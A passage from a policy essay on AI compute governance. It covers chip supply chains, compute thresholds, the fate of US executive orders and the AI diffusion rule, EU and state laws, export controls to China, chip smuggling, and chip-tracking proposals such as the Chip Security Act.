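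The AI chip supply chain should remain controllable for some years if China cooperates. Koopmanschap and Barten note that only three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the fast memory that AI chips need, that TSMC dominates the packaging that joins memory to processor, and that only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. They think that a secret factory could not currently produce frontier AI chips, because it would be too large and complex to hide. But if China operated a factory openly, other governments could not control its output. Export controls might slow the factory's progress or give China more reason to build it.

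### Is compute the wrong thing to measure?

Some critics think these trends show that compute is a poor basis for regulation. Ansari quotes the AI researcher Sara Hooker, who calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Even Lennart Heim, one of the main advocates of compute governance, has described it as a temporary phase that would end once many people could train highly capable models on ordinary hardware.

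Supporters reply that better algorithms help the leaders too. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) distinguishes algorithmic progress that reduces the compute needed for a given capability from progress that increases the capability a given amount of compute can produce. The first kind lets small projects match earlier frontier models, but the leaders can use the same algorithms with more chips to stay ahead. This is a good reply if alignment is easy, because legitimate developers can keep using stronger AI for defence. It fails during a pause, because secret projects can keep advancing while the leaders are stopped.

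Supporters can also say that frontier models still need a great deal of compute. New capabilities have usually appeared in these models first, and later in models that needed less. An authority that watches the largest developers would therefore learn about a dangerous capability before small groups could reproduce it. How long before depends on how quickly the compute needed for a given capability halves, and on whether the developer has released the model's weights, since people who can download a model don't need to train their own.

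Regulators can also lower thresholds as algorithms improve, which is the plan for the Compute Pause Button. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every 8 months, a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP would have to fall to 10²⁵ after a little over two years and to 10²⁴ after about four and a half. At the chip speed assumed earlier, a run at the 10²⁴ limit would take about 320 chips for 90 days, instead of the 32,000 needed to reach 10²⁶. Ansari cites research by Puri that found a threshold low enough to block dangerous small models would disrupt many harmless academic and business projects.

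Finding the chips would be harder still. Koopmanschap and Barten examined how data centres become harder to detect as they shrink. A site with 10,000 H100s needs cooling plants that are unusually large for a building of its size. The cooling for 1,000 chips looks like that of a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. Even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips might escape notice if its owner tried to hide it.

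By contrast, they expect tracking new chips and monitoring known sites to keep working as the threshold falls, because these methods follow each chip individually. This supports building a registry early. If every new chip is registered at the factory, governments have to search only for chips made before the registry began, and every year of delay adds to the number of those chips.

Pachocki proposes limiting results instead of compute. Developers would agree on common limits based partly on pretraining loss, and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Such limits would automatically account for better algorithms. In response, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and welcomed work on shared measures, but saw drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. Pretraining loss does not reflect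 reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. An authority also could not measure loss without access to the developer's models. Limits on loss could supplement compute thresholds among cooperative companies, but they could not reveal a secret project.

### How many years of control

The infrastructure can still cover the frontier as long as leading developers continue to build larger models, even as better algorithms let older capabilities spread beyond its reach. How long others take to catch up matters once governments use the infrastructure to stop or slow the leaders.

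If China and the other major chip owners took part, controls on compute would probably keep secret projects from overtaking a paused frontier for two to seven years. The low end assumes that a secret project has 10% of the leader's compute and that the compute needed for a given capability halves every 8 months. The high end assumes 1% of the leader's compute and a halving every 13 months. The delay could be little more than a year if AI had doubled the pace of algorithmic progress and the secret project shared in the gains. It could approach ten years if the pause greatly slowed research and few chips escaped control. Without China's participation, about a year is more realistic.

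These figures support the fifth premise for a slowdown of a few years, which may be long enough to be worthwhile if alignment is moderately difficult. They support it for a halt lasting decades only if governments also restrict research on algorithms, which is much harder to monitor than chips. New on-chip controls would take roughly five and a half to eight years to develop and spread, so a slowdown that began too early might lose its effect before the controls were ready.

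## Have the rules survived politics?

Controlling compute also requires legal powers, which a government can lose even while chips remain scarce. The political half of the fifth premise is that the rules and institutions will outlast changes of government and pressure from industry. Since 2023, the US federal government has dropped two major sets of compute rules, while the European Union and several American states have written compute thresholds into legislation.

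### An order that lasted less than fifteen months

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. It set the US reporting thresholds for training runs and computing clusters described earlier, and it required the Commerce Department to propose identity checks on foreign customers of American cloud companies. The reporting duties relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from companies for national defence.

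Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), the text of Executive Order 14148, lists it among 78 revoked actions and gives no reason specific to AI. Republicans had promised the repeal in their 2024 platform, arguing that the order held back innovation. Some writers, including Ansari, wrongly name Executive Order 14179 as the revoking order. Trump signed that one three days later, and it told officials to review what agencies had done under Biden's order.

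Companies had reported some information by then, but it isn't public. In January 2024 the White House announced that it had used the Defense Production Act to make developers of the most powerful systems report to the Commerce Department. The Bureau of Industry and Security later mentioned running a pilot survey that year. It never published the answers, and the Act restricts the release of confidential business information. Few finished models, if any, had passed 10²⁶ FLOP then, so the government probably learned more about companies' plans and safety tests than about reportable models.

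Neither of the two rules that the Commerce Department proposed in 2024 took effect. The revocation required the president's advisers to review everything agencies had done under the revoked orders and to rescind, replace or amend it, but it did not automatically cancel the proposed rules. Because proposed rules are not binding, officials could drop them by not finalizing them.

The proposal for cloud customer checks was based on Executive Order 13984, which Trump himself had signed on January 19, 2021, as a defence against foreign hackers. His 2025 list of revocations starts with the next order, 13985, and leaves his own in place. Yet five years after he signed it, *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) still found no dedicated system of controls for cloud services. The change of president can't fully explain this, because the Biden administration had also left the rule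 unfinished after four years.

### The rule that divided the world into tiers

A week before Biden left office, his administration issued a much more ambitious measure, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. It would have extended licensing of advanced AI chips to most of the world, with different treatment for three groups of countries:

- The United States and 18 close allies could obtain chips with few restrictions.
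- Most other countries, including India, Israel and 17 members of the EU, would each have a general cap equivalent to about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips through 2027. Small orders, of up to about 1,700 chips a year for each buyer, did not count towards it.
- China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes could expect a refusal.

Fifty thousand H100s are enough for one 90-day training run of 10²⁶ FLOP at the faster of the two chip speeds used earlier, but not quite enough at the slower speed.

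The rule came closer than any other to a worldwide system for steering compute. Companies could exceed its caps if they qualified as trusted operators by meeting security standards for their data centres and accepting limits on where they built. A trusted company from the top group of countries had to keep at least 75% of its AI compute in that group and no more than 7% in any one country of the middle group. Trusted American companies also had to keep at least half of their AI compute in the United States.

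Nvidia and Oracle argued that the rule would drive foreign buyers to other suppliers. The European Commission objected that the rule treated its member states differently from one another, and Microsoft warned that countries in the middle group would turn to China. Unlike most large AI companies, Anthropic supported the rule with some changes.

On May 13, 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it. It cited the burden on companies and the harm to relations with countries in the middle group. By the end of 2025 it had not published the formal notice of withdrawal, so the text remained in the export regulations but had no practical effect.

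The administration replaced this worldwide system with separate deals, starting with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, and with conditions on individual licences. Some of the older ideas have returned in this form. According to Tang and Tran, licences to sell Nvidia's H200 chips to China, available since January 2026, require sellers to identify the final users and disclose who will have remote access. The House of Representatives has also passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export-control powers to cloud computing and require more customer checks.

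### Thresholds in European and state law

The EU's AI Act has been in force since August 2024. Since August 2025, developers have had to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model has passed, or will pass, 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In November 2025, as part of a plan to simplify the EU's digital rules, the Commission proposed delaying the duties for high-risk uses of AI but left the 10²⁵ threshold unchanged.

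California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Their developers must report serious safety incidents, and those with revenue above $500 million a year must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act uses the same compute threshold and takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois has since enacted its own frontier AI law (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026).

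These state laws use compute to decide which developers have duties, but they don't require anyone to report a large cluster or identify cloud customers. An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would have required operators of large clusters to check their customers and be able to shut down the customers' work, but Newsom vetoed it in 2024. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that the state bills that followed focused more on transparency and less on liability. SB 53 may have been easier to pass and keep because it leaves out much of what a government would need for a slowdown.

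### Federal attempts to override the states

In 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI as part of a budget bill. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported that senators then tried to make federal broadband money conditional on states' compliance. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. In December 2025 Trump issued Executive Order 14365, which set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so his administration still needed judges or Congress to block those laws.

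Congress returned to the idea in June 2026 with a draft of the Great American AI Act, by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. It would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The law firm DLA Piper thought the override could cover all three state frontier laws (*Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet for frontier AI safety, but thought that overriding so many state laws would make it harmful on balance.

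Obernolte and Trahan's next version, the FRONTIER Act of July 2026, had a narrower override. Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* explains that it would override new state laws on auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosure for frontier models, but generally leave states in charge of how people use AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which campaigns for AI regulation, objected that the override would start immediately and never expire, while the federal system of private auditors would take years to build. In the meantime, companies might have faced neither the state rules nor a working federal replacement.

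By December 2026 the position had changed greatly. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare three leading federal bills and find that none would override stronger state laws.

The states owe much of this success to people with little interest in compute. Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and the Institute for Family Studies were among the signers, along with AI safety groups, of a September 2026 letter to the Senate opposing the trade of strong state laws for weaker federal ones (ARI, 2026). Some conservatives also defend the states' right to make their own rules. Representative Chip Roy of Texas called federal override a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. No comparable coalition supported Biden's reporting requirement.

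### Legal form, cost and allies

| Measure | Legal form | Who bears most of the cost | Main defenders | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting under Executive Order 14110 | Executive order | A few large companies | The Biden administration and AI safety groups | Revoked |
| Cloud customer checks | Proposed agency rule | Cloud companies and resellers | Security officials and researchers | Never took effect |
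| AI diffusion rule | Agency rule | Chip and cloud companies, and countries with caps | The Biden administration, some security experts and Anthropic | Abandoned |
| EU AI Act threshold | Statute | The largest developers, many of them American | EU institutions and AI safety groups | In force, with fines |
| California and New York thresholds | Statute | The largest developers | State politicians, consumer and family groups, and AI safety groups | In force in California, and from January 2027 in New York |

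A rule's legal form determines how many people must agree to remove it. A president can revoke an executive order without anyone else's agreement. An agency must publish a notice to formally withdraw a rule, but officials can stop enforcing it in a day, as they did with the diffusion rule. Opponents of a state law need a majority in the legislature and usually the governor's signature to repeal it, or they need Congress or the courts to override it. The European Parliament and a large majority of member governments must agree to amend the AI Act.

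The US reporting requirement was cheap, even by the industry estimate discussed earlier, but it was repealed because it depended on one president and his opponent had promised to remove it. The diffusion rule had the same weakness, and it also gave powerful companies and dozens of governments a reason to want it removed.

These cases can't show how much of the difference comes from legal form, because the statutes also require less and might have lasted longer even as executive orders. The statutes are also new. The AI Act, SB 53 and the RAISE Act have existed for about four and a half years combined. If each had faced a nearly 50% risk of repeal every year, there would still be a 5% chance that all three had survived this long. None has yet faced a new government that wanted to repeal it and could do so alone, which is what ended Executive Order 14110.

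A law can also stay in force but achieve little. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this point about a proposed requirement to assess frontier models. Its strength would depend on whether the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had enough staff and tools to keep up with every release. A hostile government could weaken such a law by cutting CAISI's budget, without repealing any of it.

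### The bills before Congress

The three bills that Hashim and colleagues compare would give federal oversight the statutory basis that Executive Order 14110 lacked. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least demanding and sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

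The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by two Democrats and one Republican, goes furthest. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. CAISI could also require developers to stay within limits on how fast capabilities grow or on the "inputs to the development of frontier models". Compute is one of those inputs, so this clause could become the legal basis for a slowdown.

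Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, although emergency powers to halt a model would start almost immediately. If Congress passed it in January 2027, the main duties would begin in mid-2028. That could be too late if the AI Futures Project's forecasts, described earlier, are right.

The bills also focus on models and their developers. Even if one passed, a chip registry or general checks on cloud customers would probably need separate legislation.

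None of the three is close to becoming law. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that same week that Trump still opposed regulation. Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027 must start again in the next one. Democrats will then control Congress, but they would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto.

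The SAFE AI Act's Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah, matters beyond her vote because a law backed by both parties is less likely to be undone at the next change of government. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a statement from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, Maloy praises the bill for leaving room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards.

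### Can lapsed rules return in time?

Critics can cite the repeal of Executive Order 14110 as proof that the insurance may lapse just before society needs it. Anthropic announced its Mythos model fifteen months after Trump revoked the order. Bullock writes that the model's hacking abilities caused a remarkable change in the administration's attitude to AI risk. During those fifteen months, officials had no general system of mandatory reporting on frontier training.

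The usual reply is that governments can restore rules quickly when they have a reason to. About two months after the Mythos announcement, Trump signed an order asking companies to let the government assess frontier models for up to 30 days before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). A second order and an agreement with the industry followed in September. The White House has since given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. Congress can also move fast at the drafting stage. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* reports that the core of the Great American AI Act went from discussion draft to introduced bill in seven weeks. Earlier drafting also helped, since the 10²⁶ threshold from Biden's order reappeared in state laws and in the July version of the FRONTIER Act.

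But what returned differed from what had lapsed. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that the June order gave the government no power to approve or block a release. The administration finished the framework for these tests in August but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Hashim and colleagues think the administration was in effect requiring approval before release by December. Even so, a check on finished models comes too late to stop a dangerous training run, and it doesn't show where the chips are.

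The earlier rules suggest how long a fuller return would take. The Biden administration took about three months to start compulsory reporting and more than ten to propose a permanent rule, which it never finished. The cloud customer checks are still not in force almost six years after Trump first ordered them. Officials could save time by reusing the old draft, but they would still have to consult the industry, hire staff and overcome the opposition that stopped the rule before.

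The simple model from earlier can include the chance of a return. Leaving technical failure aside, let *q* be the chance that the rules are in force when leaders need them, and *r* the chance that a government can restore lapsed rules in time. The chance that the infrastructure is available is then

s = q + (1 − q) × r

If *q* is 0.3 and *r* is 0.5, then *s* is 0.65, more than twice the value used before. If *r* is only 0.1, then *s* is 0.37.

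The value of *r* differs between instruments. A restored reporting duty can cover past training runs, because developers keep their own records of them. A chip registry is harder to restore, since officials would have to trace every chip that owners had resold or moved during the gap. Statutory protection would therefore be most useful for chip records, but the laws passed so far protect reporting and disclosure by developers.

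## Export controls built for rivalry with China

Chip records are most likely to enter US law through export controls. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China mainly to keep the chips from the Chinese military and to preserve an American lead, and politicians in both parties support these aims. Their efforts have produced legal definitions of an AI chip, a licensing system and a chip-tracking bill that Congress may soon pass, which together form the most developed part of compute governance. According to the dual-purpose argument, governments could later use the same tools to verify a slowdown. But an international slowdown would need China's cooperation, and the United States designed these tools for use against China.

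### From the first controls to the H200

The Bureau of Industry and Security issued the first broad controls on AI chips in October 2022. Exporters needed a licence to sell China any chip that exceeded two limits, one on processing power and one on how fast it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia soon offered China chips with slower connections and almost the same processing power. In October 2023 the bureau closed this gap by dropping the limit on connections and relying on a measure called total processing performance:

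total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × length of each number in bits

An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores roughly 15,800, more than three times the main limit of 4,800. The bureau set lower limits for small chips that have high computing power per square millimetre, because buyers could otherwise combine many of them. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scores about 2,370.

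Since then the controls have become both tighter and looser:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| December 2024 | The bureau restricts sales to China of the fast memory that AI chips need |
| April 2025 | Nvidia needs a licence to sell the H20 to China |
| July–August 2025 | The government agrees to license H20 sales, and Nvidia and AMD agree to give it 15% of their revenue from AI chips sold to China |
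| January 2026 | The bureau starts to judge H200 licences case by case, instead of refusing them by default |
| By November 2026 | The Commerce Department has new rules on remote access to AI servers, which affect countries such as Malaysia and Singapore |

The table leaves out the diffusion rule described earlier, which never took full effect.

The H200 decision was the largest relaxation. Tang and Tran describe the H200 as about six times as powerful as the H20, previously the best chip that Chinese companies could legally buy. Sellers had to certify that their exports would not delay American orders, and shipments to China could not exceed half of equivalent shipments to US users. The chips also had to pass through an American testing laboratory on their way from Taiwan, which let the government collect a 25% tariff.

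Some researchers estimated that these terms would allow China to buy almost a million H200s. The H200 has the same peak speed as the H100, and by Epoch AI's figures, Chinese companies owned the equivalent of somewhat under 900,000 H100s at the end of 2025. A million H200s would have more than doubled their compute. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, this increase would let a Chinese project catch up at least eight months sooner. Nvidia has stopped selling H200s under these licences, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), so the full million is unlikely to arrive.

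### What a safety regime could reuse

A law to slow AI development must define the chips it covers, and export law already has a definition. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* notes that the first version of the Chip Security Act referred to two existing export categories, 3A090 and 4A090, which cover advanced chips and the computers that contain them. Companies already classify their products under these categories. Regulators would still have to add weaker chips to the definition if developers could combine enough of them for a dangerous training run.

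Export controls also provide an agency that can refuse licences and conduct investigations, but it has few investigators, and Transformer calls its resources extremely constrained. *US Reportedly Hid Trackers in Shipments to Monitor AI Chips* (Crouse, 2025) describes how US authorities have sometimes resorted to hiding tracking devices in shipments of AI servers. Trackers can work for a few suspicious deliveries, but they do not show where millions of chips are.

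Under pressure, suppliers have begun to cooperate more. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced a wider compliance programme that will require "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its location software, Fleet Intelligence, which had been optional. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the company will also set up a national security team and apply the Commerce Department's remote-access rules worldwide. *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the software covers more than 100,000 chips, or about 0.5% of the 20.2 million AI chips in Epoch AI's count. Nvidia has not said when the new requirement will start.

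Rivalry with China may help compute governance most by creating demand for chip tracking. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* presented location checks as a tool for AI governance in general, but Congress gave them serious attention only as a way to stop smuggling. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, now wants a tag on every chip that leaves the country. Dorsey's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (2026), published by the conservative Heritage Foundation, makes much the same case for tracking. Few proposals made purely for AI safety have supporters so far apart politically.

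### The scale of smuggling

In 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips. In December 2026 he acknowledged to senators that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China.

Nobody knows the total, but several cases are large. Transformer cites a *Financial Times* investigation that found $1 billion of Nvidia chips had reached China in three months of 2025. AI Frontiers cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 chips, worth $300 million, went to Russia in six months. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, traced the ownership of a $4.6 billion chip importer that was already under US scrutiny.

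Chip smuggling has led to prosecutions in Singapore, which charged three men with fraud in 2025, and in the US, where prosecutors brought a case in March 2026 over about $2.5 billion of servers. At around $37,500 per chip, the price implied by the Russian shipments, $2.5 billion would buy about 67,000 chips, enough for two simultaneous 90-day training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP at the faster chip speed used earlier. The true number is probably lower, because newer chips cost more and some of the servers may not have reached China. Smuggling on this scale could still supply a secret project, so it matters for a slowdown as well as for export policy.

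### What CSET found about tracking

In September 2026 Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen published the most detailed assessment of tracking as an enforcement tool, CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*. CSET is the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. The researchers compared six approaches:

- ping-based verification, the timing method described earlier
- other ways of locating a chip electronically
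- inventory software
- physical inspections
- video inspections
- mail-in inspections, in which owners send chips to the authorities

They judged each method by its verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. Broadly, a good method lets regulators confirm the result, locates the chip closely enough, resists cheating and is easy to repeat. Inventory software, for example, can produce a new report every day, but a regulator must trust what the owner enters. A physical inspection is more convincing but much harder to repeat at hundreds of sites.

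Pings and physical inspections did best overall. Pings become cheaper relative to inspections as the number of chips grows, because the same servers can check many more chips, while each inspection needs people on site. In a companion cost-benefit analysis, CSET concluded that the most effective system would probably combine pings with a few inspections to follow up suspicious results.

CSET calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial", which is less optimistic than IAPS's early estimate of under $1 million. It also thinks the limits of tracking have received too little attention. Pings would produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, but they would not stop it. CSET puts their accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). This is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China but not always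 Malaysia from Singapore, which matters if a licence names one country. Tang and Tran's working group described early prototypes as accurate only to within a few hundred miles, though some of its members expected quick improvement.

CSET's advice on administration may matter more for safety than its choice of method, because the central record it proposes would be close to the chip registry that a slowdown needs. CSET wants one body to know the intended location of every chip through all its resales. If each seller tracked only its own customers, one dishonest buyer would make the record unreliable. CSET suggests that the bureau, the chip designers or a trusted third party keep the record. It says a third party certified by the bureau should run the servers, because a chip designer that policed its own customers would have a conflict of interest. Companies could choose their own methods at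 first, and the bureau could later require whichever ones worked best.

### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton's bill would require tracking of exported chips. As introduced in May 2025, it gave the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to mandate a "chip security mechanism". Members of both parties introduced a matching bill in the House. In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan also recommended exploring location checks.

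The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a slower version in March 2026. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, compares its deadlines with the original ones. Rehman is a blogger with no legal training, but the comparison rests on quotations from the text:

| Requirement | May 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic mechanism on exported chips | 180 days | 1 year |
| Rule on reporting diversion and tampering | 180 days | 1 year |
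| Assessment of stronger mechanisms | 1 year | 2 years |
| Stronger mechanisms after the assessment | The department must require suitable ones | The department may require them, within 2 years |

If the committee text became law in December 2026, basic tracking might not start until December 2027, and stronger mechanisms might not start until December 2030. Members of the AI Futures Project expect AI to fully automate software engineering between those two start dates.

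The committee text also gives the department a lot of freedom. It requires only one approved mechanism per chip, which could be a periodic audit instead of a ping. Rehman objects that "periodic" doesn't mean unannounced, so an owner might have time to move incriminating equipment. The text also lets the department choose whether to keep a record of the location and user of every exported chip. Rehman wants this to be compulsory because the records could later help to verify a treaty, which is a practical use of the dual-purpose argument.

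The chip industry opposed even the slower version. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association said, as noted earlier, that chip tracking might not be feasible. In an unconfirmed account from November, relayed by Newsroom America, Representative Bill Foster recalled Nvidia's representatives privately responding to tracking proposals with "yeah, of course we can do this", though never in writing. Nvidia's decision to require location software for some customers also makes it hard to argue that simple, country-level checks are infeasible. Tamper-resistant tracking of every exported chip is a harder engineering problem, and Foster's account doesn't settle whether it can be done.

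The bill's best chance of becoming law is as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The AI Overwatch Act, which would give Congress more control over chip exports, was added to the Senate's version in July 2026, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). Lawmakers also moved to add the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act, which would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a defence bill, as Cooper and Burke (2026) note in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*.

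A scandal then gave the chip bills new momentum. In November Huang resigned after reports of a relationship with a businesswoman whom US authorities suspect of spying for China. Beijing denies the allegation. Nvidia reinstated him 11 days later. The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) quotes House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, on a "developing consensus" for limiting exports.

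On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott backed the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reports that Scott's approval was the last one needed to add all three to the defense bill, and that negotiators might release the final text within days. As described there, the Chip Security Act would require "location tracking or inventory monitoring", so companies might still be able to use the inventory tools that CSET considers less robust. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

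None of these measures is law yet. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety advocacy group, gives up to a 65% chance that at least a couple of them pass. Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip, and the hardware would check for a valid licence before it could connect. This would be much closer to a way of slowing AI development than location tracking is.

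### Controls as bargaining chips

The strongest evidence against relying on export controls for safety is that governments bargain them away in trade negotiations. When the US government allowed H20 sales again in July 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the decision to a deal over Chinese rare-earth magnets. In November 2025 the United States suspended for a year a rule that had extended its trade blacklist to companies at least half owned by blacklisted ones, and China suspended new controls on rare earths. Feldgoise's analysis, as CSET summarises it, presents the 15% payments as a financial concession in exchange for softer controls.

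The fear of another trade returned when President Xi Jinping met Trump in September 2026. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) describes Senate Democrats pressing Trump over his dealings with Xi.

Trading a chip restriction for limits on dangerous AI could be a very good bargain for safety, but in these examples the United States received minerals and money. It could also trade away chip tracking, because tracking's main political purpose is to enforce the restrictions. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told Transformer in 2025 that location verification makes sense only while the US government cares about restricting China's access to chips. A statute would make tracking harder to trade away than an agency rule would, though officials could still enforce it weakly.

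### Do the controls strengthen Chinese chipmaking?

Critics also argue that the controls push China to make its own chips, which would not appear in any American record. The evidence is mixed. China was spending heavily on its chip industry well before 2022, and Tang and Tran see no sign that permission to buy H200s has weakened its drive for independence. If sales don't reduce that drive, export bans can't be its only cause. Chinese officials reportedly made some import approvals depend on purchases of domestic chips, in a ratio of 70:30, and warned companies against buying foreign chips unless they had to.

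Bans may strengthen China's incentive to make its own chips. Tang and Tran argue that each added layer of monitoring gives China another reason to rely on its own hardware and shortens the period in which US companies have any influence. But American and allied restrictions on chipmaking equipment also slow Chinese production, and Huawei still makes far fewer chips than Nvidia. The net effect on Chinese chipmaking depends on how fast it would have grown without controls, which nobody can observe.

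### Trust between rivals

The third worry is that chip controls destroy the trust a joint slowdown would need. Beijing resents the controls. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports its response to the measures that Congress considered in July, and Chinese authorities have questioned whether Nvidia's chips are secure. Reuters reported in November that Chinese AI companies were trying to rent Nvidia-powered computing abroad because they feared new restrictions on remote access. Such renting could harm verification directly, since compute that a company rents abroad is harder to count than compute it declares at home.

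Western countries restricted technology exports to the Soviet bloc throughout the Cold War, yet the United States and the Soviet Union still signed several arms-control agreements. Official protests and a rush to rent chips are therefore weak evidence that Beijing would refuse an agreement it otherwise wanted. They do suggest that China would be suspicious of any verification tool that began as an export control.

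### Verification that China did not design

Suppose the United States and China agreed to limit frontier training, and the only tools for checking compliance were the ones that Washington had built against smuggling. Their coverage would be very uneven:

| Location and type of chip | Covered by export-control tools? |
|---|---|
| American-designed chips in third countries | Yes, if exporters sold them legally after tracking began |
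| American-designed chips licensed for sale to China | Possibly, if their owners keep them connected and don't tamper |
| Smuggled chips in China | Mostly not, though missing replies elsewhere could reveal some losses |
| Chinese-made chips | No |
| Chips that stay in the United States | No, because the Chip Security Act applies to exports |

Export records and missing chips would help American analysts estimate how much foreign hardware China had, and they could combine this with satellite images and other intelligence. Parties to an agreement can sometimes monitor each other with tools they designed themselves. In the arms agreements of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union each relied on their own satellites and promised not to interfere with the other's. But a satellite can photograph a missile silo without the silo owner's help, while a ping works only if the chip's owner keeps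 the chip powered and connected and doesn't tamper with it.

Beijing would gain almost nothing from the Act's chip tracking, because five US companies own most of the world's AI compute and the Act would not cover the chips they keep in the United States. Even if Congress extended tracking to those chips, Chinese officials would have to trust secret keys made by an American company and servers run by a contractor that the US government had certified. They could reasonably suspect that the system would report whatever Washington wanted.

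One-sided verification is a serious weakness in the stag hunt described earlier, where each country holds back only if it is at least 46% confident that the other will too. American tools might make Washington more confident that Beijing will hold back, but they could leave Beijing less than 46% confident that Washington will. Beijing would then do better to rush, and Washington, knowing this, would have less reason to hold back.

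Joint experiments can help rivals agree on how to verify a treaty, as they did with nuclear testing. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting underground tests to 150 kilotons, but disputes over how to measure the explosions delayed its ratification for years. In 1988 scientists from each country measured an explosion at the other's test site. The governments agreed on new verification rules in 1990, and the treaty took effect that December. In a similar experiment with AI chips, Chinese engineers could try to fake the chips' locations in an American data centre while American engineers did the same in China, using chips and servers from both countries.

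The export-control tools would help the United States judge how much foreign compute China had, but they could not verify a US–China agreement unless the two countries redesigned them together. The technical methods, the chip classifications and any records officials had started to keep would be most likely to survive a redesign. An agreement could also remove the legal reason for tracking. The Chip Security Act's mechanisms check whether chips have illegally reached "destinations of concern". If Washington lifted its sales ban in return for Chinese limits on training, China might no longer be such a destination, and the duty to track chips there would lapse just as inspectors began to need the tracking data.

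## Surveillance, and designs that reveal less

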